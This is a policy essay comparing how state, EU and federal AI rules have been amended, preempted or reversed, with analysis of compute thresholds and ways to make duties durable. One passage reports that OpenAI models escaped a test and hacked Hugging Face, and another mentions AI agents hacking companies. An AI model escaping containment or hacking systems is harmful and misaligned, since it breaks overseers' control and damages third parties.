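The amendment passed the state senate 58–1 in January 2026 and the assembly in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article of law that RAISE had created and replaced it with a new one.

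| Subject | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | Ban on deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
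| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office that can write rules, plus the attorney general |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

On a literal reading, the original version was in force for eight days, from 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it, until the amendment moved the start date to 2027. Nobody appears to have tried to enforce it in that time.

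Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the core transparency requirements "remain largely intact". That is fair for the publication requirements, but the amendments removed the deployment ban, the only part of RAISE that could have stopped a release. They also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Under the original text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text covers unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, which excludes a theft by spies that hurts nobody.

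The amendment strengthened the law in other ways. Large developers must now register with the new office within the Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. The office can also issue rules requiring more reporting, without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California did not give its own agency such broad power.

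RAISE is weak evidence that statutes are easy to undo. Hochul's bargaining power came from the threat of a veto, which disappeared once the bill became law, so the amendment was in effect the last stage of enactment. The state has since prepared to enforce the amended law. In November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit for AI cases, and the new office opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

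### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it goes a significant step further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

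Under the Illinois law, disclosure to the state and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Legislators agreed to a later start before passing the bill. They also clarified who may act as an auditor and how to protect confidential information, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). There is no sign that they have amended the law since it passed.

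According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few developers could give up all three markets, and a company can't easily write a separate safety framework for each. Repeal in one state would therefore change little for companies as long as the other two kept their laws, but a federal override could remove all three laws at once.

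### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, rather than targeting frontier AI. It therefore applied to ordinary employers and banks as well as AI companies. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

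In their regular 2025 session, Colorado legislators could not agree on how to revise the state's AI Act. They failed again in a special session that Governor Polis called in August, and instead postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026 (Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025)). A working group that included legislators and staff from the governor's and attorney general's offices then looked for a compromise, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026).

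In April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement of Colorado's AI law in a suit that involved the Justice Department and the AI company xAI. The law never took effect, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement still covers AI used in important decisions, but it relies on disclosure. Duball, in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, reports that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. Developers must instead disclose information such as a system's intended and harmful uses and the categories of its training data. These duties may start late. LawFuel reported that enforcement depends on rules from the attorney general, whose work on them was subject to a court stay.

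Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the rewrite to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor. The governor's objections probably mattered more, because he first raised them the day he signed the law, and the first delay came months before the Trump administration began its campaign of lawsuits. The federal suit may still have weakened the position of legislators who wanted to keep the original law.

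### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, resemble Colorado's original law. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

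The omnibus delayed the start for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards that companies can follow to comply.

The European Commission had proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it needed approval from both the European Parliament and the member states' ministers. Besides granting delays, they banned additional uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

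### What the EU did not postpone

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the closest European equivalent to the American frontier laws, began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, must also test and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

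The European Commission could not penalise violations of the AI Act's rules on frontier models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on schedule, so reports that the EU "delayed the AI Act" are misleading about frontier AI. The delay gave 16 more months to companies such as those selling recruitment software built on these models.

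### The 2025 moratorium

Congress as well as state legislatures can undo a state AI law, because under the Constitution valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of the budget reconciliation bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to drop its own version, a pause tied to broadband money.

Outside reconciliation, a preemption bill needs 60 Senate votes, so the filibuster that makes a federal AI safety law hard to pass also protects state AI laws.

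### Executive Order 14365

After the moratorium failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. The order called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until one existed, directed agencies to act against the "most onerous" state laws.

An executive order cannot itself repeal or suspend a state statute. To override SB 53, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid agency rule that conflicts with it, or a court ruling that it is unlawful. The order pursued all three and added financial pressure:

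- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws and to make the states that had them ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices does so.
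- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

### Lawsuits and funding conditions

The litigation campaign has had one clear success. The Justice Department supported the suit against Colorado's law, and Colorado replaced the law within weeks of the April stay. In August 2026 the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. A judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

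Neither law regulates frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April that the New York and California laws "could be prime targets", but the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over either of them or over Illinois's. In November the department set up another AI task force, separate from the one challenging state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the new group as coordinating civil and criminal cases that involve AI.

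The outcome of a suit against the frontier laws would be uncertain. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farms elsewhere. A free speech argument looks more promising, because SB 53 and RAISE mainly require companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. The states could reply that facts about safety testing are less controversial than a company's views on hate speech.

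The funding conditions have had no visible effect on frontier laws. No state appears to have lost money over one, and Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order. Illinois enacted the most demanding of the three laws seven months later. The threat may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere from proposing bills, though that would be hard to detect.

The administration has also focused its regulatory efforts on other kinds of law. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had repealed two months earlier.

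### Preemption bills since the order

In early 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state laws on "AI development". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year.

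House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress has passed neither draft, and the main federal safety bills pending in early December would leave stronger state laws in place.

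A three-year freeze like the one in the June draft would have suspended SB 53 without repealing it. California could have resumed enforcing the law when the freeze expired, unless Congress had extended the freeze, which would again have required 60 Senate votes.

Under their frontier AI laws, California and New York can also each let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. If it later stops meeting that condition, the state must withdraw the permission, and the state duty applies again. A president who revoked a federal reporting rule could therefore restore the state duties.

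### How the changes compare with executive reversals

Statutes took more people to change than executive measures did, and more of each statute survived.

| Measure | Who had to agree to the change | Time from adoption to change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | The president | 15 months | No reporting duty |
| AI Diffusion Rule | The Commerce Department | 4 months to non-enforcement, 22 to repeal | Two provisions on chips |
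| June 2026 order to Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary | 18 days | No licence requirement, but some commitments by the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Both chambers and the governor | 3 months | Publication and incident reporting, but no deployment ban |
| Colorado's AI Act | Both chambers and the governor | 24 months | Disclosure duties |
| EU high-risk duties | The European Parliament and member states' ministers | 24 months | Nearly all the duties, 12 to 16 months later |

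The statutes in the table changed for different reasons from the executive measures. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 and Diffusion Rule fell after a president from the other party took office, whereas Hochul and Polis each cut back a law they had signed. None of these statutes has yet faced a new government that opposed it.

New York, Colorado and the EU all cut back their laws before companies had to comply in practice, just as the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before its compliance date. Legislators have not cut back SB 53 or the EU's duties on general-purpose models, both of which already apply. One explanation is that companies stop lobbying against a duty once they have paid to comply with it. But SB 53 may have survived because it required little that large developers weren't already doing, in which case an earlier start would not have prevented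 the cuts to Colorado's law.

The number of companies affected probably matters too. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules burdened thousands of businesses that merely use AI, while the frontier laws apply to a few developers.

State laws are also an imperfect guide to how a federal statute would fare. State legislatures generally have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, so a bare majority and a willing governor can rewrite an AI law in a few weeks. A federal statute would be much harder to rewrite, and it could not be preempted.

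The record is also very short. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the EU's general-purpose duties for sixteen, though the EU had been able to impose penalties for only the last four. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so SB 53 will be the first of the three state laws to come under a governor who did not sign it.

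Illinois's annual audit is probably the duty most vulnerable to an early cut. It is the most demanding requirement in the three state laws, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent. Developers can also lobby against it throughout the 2027 legislative session, before the duty takes effect in January 2028.

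## Whether reversibility is a reason to avoid existing authority

A duty based on existing authority can usually start sooner than a statute, but a new administration can remove it more easily. A statute is therefore the better choice when Congress is ready to pass one. When Congress isn't ready, the alternative to a short-lived duty may be no duty at all. Avoiding existing authority then makes sense only if the duty would achieve very little or do lasting harm, for example by making a statute less likely.

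### The case against relying on existing authority

The simplest objection is that a duty protects people only while it is in force, so Thrower's warning that executive orders are less durable than laws matters for AI, where the most dangerous models probably don't exist yet. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 before developers had trained many of the models it was meant to cover.

Repealing a rule does not undo what the rule has already achieved. If a developer finds and fixes a flaw in 2027 because a rule required a test, the flaw stays fixed after the rule is repealed. It is also misleading to compare a short-lived executive duty with a long-lived statutory one, because Congress was not close to passing a federal reporting statute in 2023.

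A related worry is that companies will not invest in complying with a duty they expect to disappear. In a 1991 paper on reforms in developing countries, the economist Dani Rodrik used a model to show that even moderate doubt about whether a reform will last can discourage investment as much as a heavy tax. A developer that expects a testing rule to last two years might hire contractors to run the tests instead of building a permanent safety team.

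The risk of reversal matters more when a rule is expensive to comply with and companies cannot recover the money. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would have taken companies so little time that doubts about its future would hardly have changed their plans. But a duty to protect model weights against foreign intelligence services could require new buildings, specialised hardware and years of work. Existing authority is therefore better suited to reporting and testing than to duties that require large investments before they bring any benefit.

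Executive action may also relieve pressure on Congress. In an example Mehra gives from outside AI, a contaminated baby formula plant closed in February 2022, and in May Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to speed up production elsewhere. Mehra argues that officials had three months to prevent a crisis, and that resorting to the act did not fix the underlying causes, including regulations that limited competition.

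The example is less convincing as evidence about Congress. Within about two months of Biden's action, Congress passed one law that made it easier for low-income families to switch brands in a shortage and another that suspended tariffs on imported formula until the end of the year. Neither law rewrote the regulations Mehra blames, but the president's action didn't stop Congress from legislating.

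A rule issued late in a presidential term also risks the reissue bar, which would limit later administrations. This is a reason to finish a rule early in the term, or to leave a very late one unfinished, but it has little bearing on a rule that an agency issues in a president's first year.

### Power without standards

The remaining objection is that officials can use existing authority arbitrarily. Rozenshtein described the June 2026 order to Anthropic as a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have made that easier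 to check.

Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set proper standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that an outside assessment had found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

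People who want less regulation have a similar concern. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published two reactions to Executive Order 14409 in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Wayne Crews warned that the order's "trusted partners" could become a way to favour selected firms, and that voluntary cooperation could turn into unofficial regulation. Jessica Melugin wanted Congress to deliberate carefully on how to balance safety with innovation.

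A statute with standards can have the opposite fault and make the government too slow to stop a dangerous model. In October 2026 a draft of Anthropic's proposed bill leaked. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, and took the draft as a sign that the company would settle for far too little.

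The objection to arbitrary power is strong, but it has little to do with reversibility. A permanent power without standards would be worse than a temporary one. The Commerce Department could also publish criteria without waiting for Congress.

### The case for using existing authority

The main advantage of existing authority is speed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 days for five of its tasks, including setting up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department can act even faster with an is-informed letter.

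An ordinary rule is much slower. California's legislators introduced SB 53, a frontier AI bill, in January 2025 and the governor signed it that September, which was less time than the department took to propose its reporting rule. Congress is usually slower than California, but the comparison shows that existing authority saves time only if officials start early and keep working.

Another argument is that governments should learn more before they make rules permanent. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A temporary executive duty seems to resolve this dilemma, because officials can try it and drop it if it fails.

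Legislators would also struggle to write some rules today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the leaked bill left out some of the company's ideas on pacing AI development because they were new. Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into law.

However, a government can learn from a duty only if the duty lasts long enough. Executive Order 14110 produced one round of survey answers but was revoked before the department could compare them with a second. A statute can also be designed for learning. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give the example of SB 53, which lets developers choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later. The need to learn is therefore a better argument for starting with modest duties than for avoiding statutes.

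Existing authority also makes mistakes easier to correct. The Commerce Department withdrew the June order after 18 days. Legislators can take much longer, even when a regulated company asks for a stricter law. In August 2026, after its models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislature had not done so by early December.

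But the same legal power that lets the executive branch correct a mistake quickly also lets it remove a good rule quickly. The June order may also have needed correcting because the department issued it so fast. Comments from security researchers might have exposed the weakness in the government's evidence before Anthropic had to shut off the models.

The last argument for existing authority is accountability to voters. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in a 2001 article, *Presidential Administration*, that presidential control of agencies helps the public see who is responsible for a policy. On this view, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 was democracy working as it should. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and after Trump won, he revoked it on his first day in office. If the policy had been a statute, a minority of senators could have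 blocked its repeal even though the winning side had campaigned against it.

Few people based their vote on that promise, though, and the senators who can block a repeal are elected too. Kagan's argument also requires the public to know what the president has done. It works well for a published executive order, but not for a confidential letter to one company or a classified threshold that decides which models the government reviews.

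### The 10^26 threshold as a test

A technical threshold written into a statute can fail to cover highly capable models, as happened with the threshold of 10^26 operations for training computation that Biden's order introduced and state legislators copied. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that some of these models set new performance records.

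The figure also includes training after the main stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, may still have exceeded the threshold. California's law still covers a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model don't apply to smaller ones. The law might not cover a new company at all if it built a dangerous model with less computation.

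Researchers had expected this problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that better algorithms gradually reduce the computation needed for a given ability, which weakens the link between a fixed threshold and risk. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that the usual count of training computation is incomplete. The total was a fair guide to a model's abilities when developers spent 90–99% of it on the first stage of training. They now also use methods such as distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, and the usual count may leave out the other model's computation.

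Anthropic had expected computation to grow faster. In early 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be "much bigger", according to a note that Willison (2025) quotes. Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also become too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at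 about 10^27 operations.

The same threshold can be too high to cover an efficient frontier model and too low to exempt ordinary start-ups. Legislators who lower it to cover efficient models also bring more start-ups under the rule.

Biden's order let the Commerce Department replace the threshold as the technology changed, whereas legislators have to pass an amendment to change a number written into a statute. Existing authority therefore adapts more easily to new technology than a statute with a fixed number.

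### Can a statute delegate the updates?

A statute can let an agency update the number. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the act's 10^25 threshold and add other measures as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. Congress could do much the same. American courts usually accept such delegations if the statute gives the agency a guiding principle, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a broad one that lets the Federal Communications Commission set the size of a telephone and internet subsidy fund.

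The agency would need power to change the measure as well as the number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, to help set shared limits. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't reflect what later training adds. Three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital. If Congress had replaced computation with loss, the law would not have captured those gains.

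Delegating the threshold to an agency brings back some of the risk of reversal. A hostile administration could raise the threshold until the law covered no models, and Congress could disapprove a friendly administration's update with 51 votes in the Senate. Even so, the agency would usually need notice and comment to change the threshold, and the underlying duty would remain in the statute, where a later administration could revive it.

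The reply therefore refutes the claim that a statute must permanently fix a number that will soon be out of date. It helps less with getting a bill passed, because legislators will fight over the threshold, as the dispute over Anthropic's draft shows. Some may refuse to vote for a duty if an agency can later extend it to companies in their states.

### An illustrative example over eight years

A simple calculation can show how much the risk of reversal should count. Its numbers are illustrative, not predictions about any particular rule or bill.

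Suppose the Commerce Department can issue a testing rule that takes effect six months from now. A new president takes office at the end of year 3 and has a 60% chance of repealing the rule at once. If the rule survives, it lasts until the end of year 8. Congress might instead pass a statute that imposes the same duty from the end of year 2 to the end of year 8.

The rule is certain to last from month 6 to the end of year 3, which is 2.5 years. It then has a 40% chance of lasting another five years. Its expected life is:

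2.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.5 years

The statute lasts six years, but only if Congress passes it. With a 50% chance of passage, its expected life is 0.5 × 6 = 3 years. To match the rule's expected life of 4.5 years, its chance of passage would have to be 4.5 ÷ 6, or 75%.

| Chance that the new president repeals the rule | Expected life of the rule | Chance of passage the statute needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
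| 0% | 7.5 years | Cannot match it |
| 60% | 4.5 years | 75% |
| 100% | 2.5 years | About 42% |

The government can issue the rule and still ask Congress for a statute, so it need not choose between them. If the statute passes, the rule covers the 1.5 years before the statute takes effect and the statute covers the next six, for a total of 7.5 years. If the statute fails, the rule still has its expected life of 4.5 years.

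Issuing the rule might make Congress less likely to act, so let q be the chance that the statute passes after the rule is in place. The expected number of years with a duty is then:

7.5 × q + 4.5 × (1 − q) = 4.5 + 3q

Even if issuing the rule first leaves no chance of a statute (q = 0), it gives 4.5 years, compared with three years for a statute that has a 50% chance of passing and no rule before it. Under these assumptions, issuing the rule first is better.

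The case against the rule is stronger if the new president is certain to repeal it. The rule then lasts only 2.5 years when no statute passes, and the calculation becomes:

7.5 × q + 2.5 × (1 − q) = 2.5 + 5q

This equals three years when q is 0.1. Issuing the rule first is therefore a mistake only if it cuts the statute's chance of passing from 50% to below 10%.

An executive rule can do more harm when a statute is likely to pass. If the statute has a 90% chance of passing without the rule, its expected life is 5.4 years. A rule that is certain to be repealed then does more harm than good if it cuts that chance by more than 32 percentage points. If the rule has a 60% chance of repeal, the cut has to exceed 60 points before the rule does more harm than good.

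### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats every year under a duty as equally valuable, but the rule and the statute may differ in quality. An agency using a power that Congress wrote for another purpose might be able to require reports but not independent audits. If a year under the rule is worth only half a year under the statute, repeal is certain, and the statute has a 50% chance of passing, the rule becomes a mistake once it cuts that chance by just over 18 points.

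The timing of the danger matters even more. If the serious danger comes after year 3 and the new president is certain to repeal the rule, the rule prevents none of it, and any reduction in the statute's chance of passing is a loss. If the danger comes in the first two years, only the rule can help. Anyone who expects AI abilities to advance very quickly should therefore care less about whether a duty survives the next election and more about how soon it starts.

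The calculation also leaves out the reissue bar. A rule that starts in month 6 would be well outside the lookback period, provided the department submits it to Congress promptly. If officials finished the rule just before the new president arrived, disapproval would be a real risk, and most of the harm would come after year 8, when the example ends.

However, the example assumes that nobody weakens the statute or leaves it unenforced. The new president could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law, so six years is a generous estimate.

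### Does executive action displace legislation?

Adopting an executive rule early may not be worth it if the rule keeps Congress from passing a statute. The best evidence that executive rules displace legislation comes from export controls. The statute authorizing those controls lapsed in August 2001, and George W. Bush kept the regulations going under emergency economic powers. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The temporary arrangement worked well enough that Congress left it in place for 17 years.

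But these controls also show that executive action can last. Companies needed export licences throughout the 17 years, under presidents of both parties. Congress's slowness mattered little to anyone who mainly wanted to keep the duty in force.

By contrast, President Bush set up military tribunals by order in November 2001, and Congress did not authorise them by statute until 2006, within four months of a Supreme Court ruling that June that he had exceeded existing law. The order seems to have displaced legislation until the Court ruled against it. Executive rules on AI could do the same, and a court is less likely to force Congress to act because export controls are largely exempt from judicial review.

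Immigration gives more mixed evidence. Congress failed to pass a law protecting people brought to the United States as children, both while an executive programme for them was secure and when it was in danger. Barack Obama created the programme, which the Supreme Court later considered in *Regents*, in 2012. A year later the Senate voted 68–32 for a bill that would have given these people a path to citizenship, so the programme had not removed the demand for a law. The House never voted on that bill. After Trump announced the end of the programme in 2017, the Senate tried again and rejected every proposal.

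These three well-known cases can't show how often executive action displaces legislation. Presidents tend to act alone when Congress is deadlocked, so deadlock may explain both the executive order and the absence of a statute after it. A fair test would compare problems on which presidents acted with similar problems on which they didn't.

The record on AI offers little evidence that Congress will act if the executive holds back. From the revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 until early December 2026, developers faced no general federal duty to report on their models. If such duties were the main thing relieving pressure on Congress, their absence should have made a bill easier to pass. Members drafted several bills, but Congress passed none. Other obstacles may explain this, including the dispute over state laws and a president who opposed strong regulation, but a new reporting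 rule would not have created either obstacle.

The June order to Anthropic may even have increased interest in a statute. It led Rozenshtein to call for one, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the order's effects on industry compliance and future policymaking. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of AI agents hacking other companies probably mattered at least as much as the order.

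California offers a clearer case of executive action prompting legislative proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom used an executive order to convene experts and ask them how the state should update its AI laws. Their recommendations, published in November 2026, include safety standards set by the state, compulsory outside testing, and power to shut down a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He also used the order to tell agencies to speed up work on two new laws about organisations that check AI systems. The order left a gap that only legislators could fill, whereas a federal letter that stops a dangerous model may make legislators think the problem is solved.

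None of these cases suggests that a modest testing or reporting rule would cut a statute's chance of passing by 40 percentage points. Displacement is more plausible when an executive measure does nearly everything the proposed law would. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips will be a useful test, because it partly overlaps with the proposed Remote Access Security Act. If senators who supported the bill now drop it and cite the rule, that would be direct evidence of displacement in AI policy.

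## Ways to make an AI obligation harder to reverse

How long an AI obligation lasts depends on more than its legal form. An agency may need a year to repeal a well-supported rule, while a president can announce on the first day in office that officials will stop enforcing a statute. Drafters can make either a rule or a statute more likely to last, though nearly every protection means giving up speed, flexibility or votes.

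### Rules, records and contracts under existing authority

An agency can protect an AI obligation in a presidential order from revocation by turning the order into a final rule. Doing so takes months of procedure and exposes the obligation to the Congressional Review Act, which covers agency rules but not presidential orders. Under the Act, Congress can disapprove a rule, which also bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. A final rule adds less protection for export controls, because they can be repealed quickly.

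Finishing a rule early in a presidential term keeps it out of the Congressional Review Act's lookback period. It also gives courts time to uphold the rule, and companies time to adapt to it, before the next election. This works only if companies must also comply early, which the Diffusion Rule did not require. But an agency that acts in the first year of a term has less evidence, and a rule with little evidence behind it is easier to repeal.

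Under *Fox*, an agency that contradicts its own factual findings must explain itself in more detail, so specific findings protect a rule better than general ones. If the Commerce Department wrote only that frontier AI may endanger national security, a later administration could reply that it weighs the danger differently. If the department instead recorded that testers got working attack code from four of six models and that each test cost $200,000, the later administration would have to dispute those numbers or explain why they no longer mattered. The department can also justify each duty separately, so that a court can strike down one and leave the rest. Neither step helps much with an export rule, because courts seldom review the reasons for repealing one.

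The government can also require testing or incident reporting in its contracts to buy AI models. A new president's policy change does not by itself alter those contracts. But contracts protect companies better than they protect the public. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress withdrew accounting treatment that regulators had promised them. A testing requirement is a company's promise to the government, so officials can waive it or end the contract. Contracts also bind only developers that sell to the government.

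### *Loper Bright* and changes of interpretation

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes it harder for an agency to change its reading of a statute. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the agency had previously read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide the meaning themselves, though they can still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one it adopted early and has kept.

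In the fight over net neutrality, the Federal Communications Commission classed broadband as a heavily regulated telecommunications service in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and restored the classification in 2024. Courts largely accepted the contradictory 2015 and 2017 readings of the statute. In January 2025 an appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and held that the statute does not allow the classification. A later commission would probably need a new law to bring it back.

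This stability can protect an AI duty or prevent one. Once a court has held that "deployment" in a testing statute includes a developer's internal use of a model, a hostile administration cannot redefine the word. But if a court read the Defense Production Act narrowly, later presidents could not use it to impose reporting duties either. Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by defining the main terms in the statute and expressly authorizing an agency to define the terms they want it to adjust, which *Loper Bright* still allows. The ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it may matter less for export controls.

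### Duties that do not wait for an agency

A statute can bind companies directly, as SB 53 does by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. If an agency has to write the duty first, a hostile administration can decline to write it. But legislators who impose a duty directly must get the details right in advance.

Some duties need agency rules, and a lawsuit over a missed deadline may take years. Congress can add pressure by attaching a consequence to delay. In 1984 it barred companies from burying certain hazardous wastes after fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards. This gave industry a strong reason to want the standards, and the agency, which had missed many earlier deadlines, largely met the new ones.

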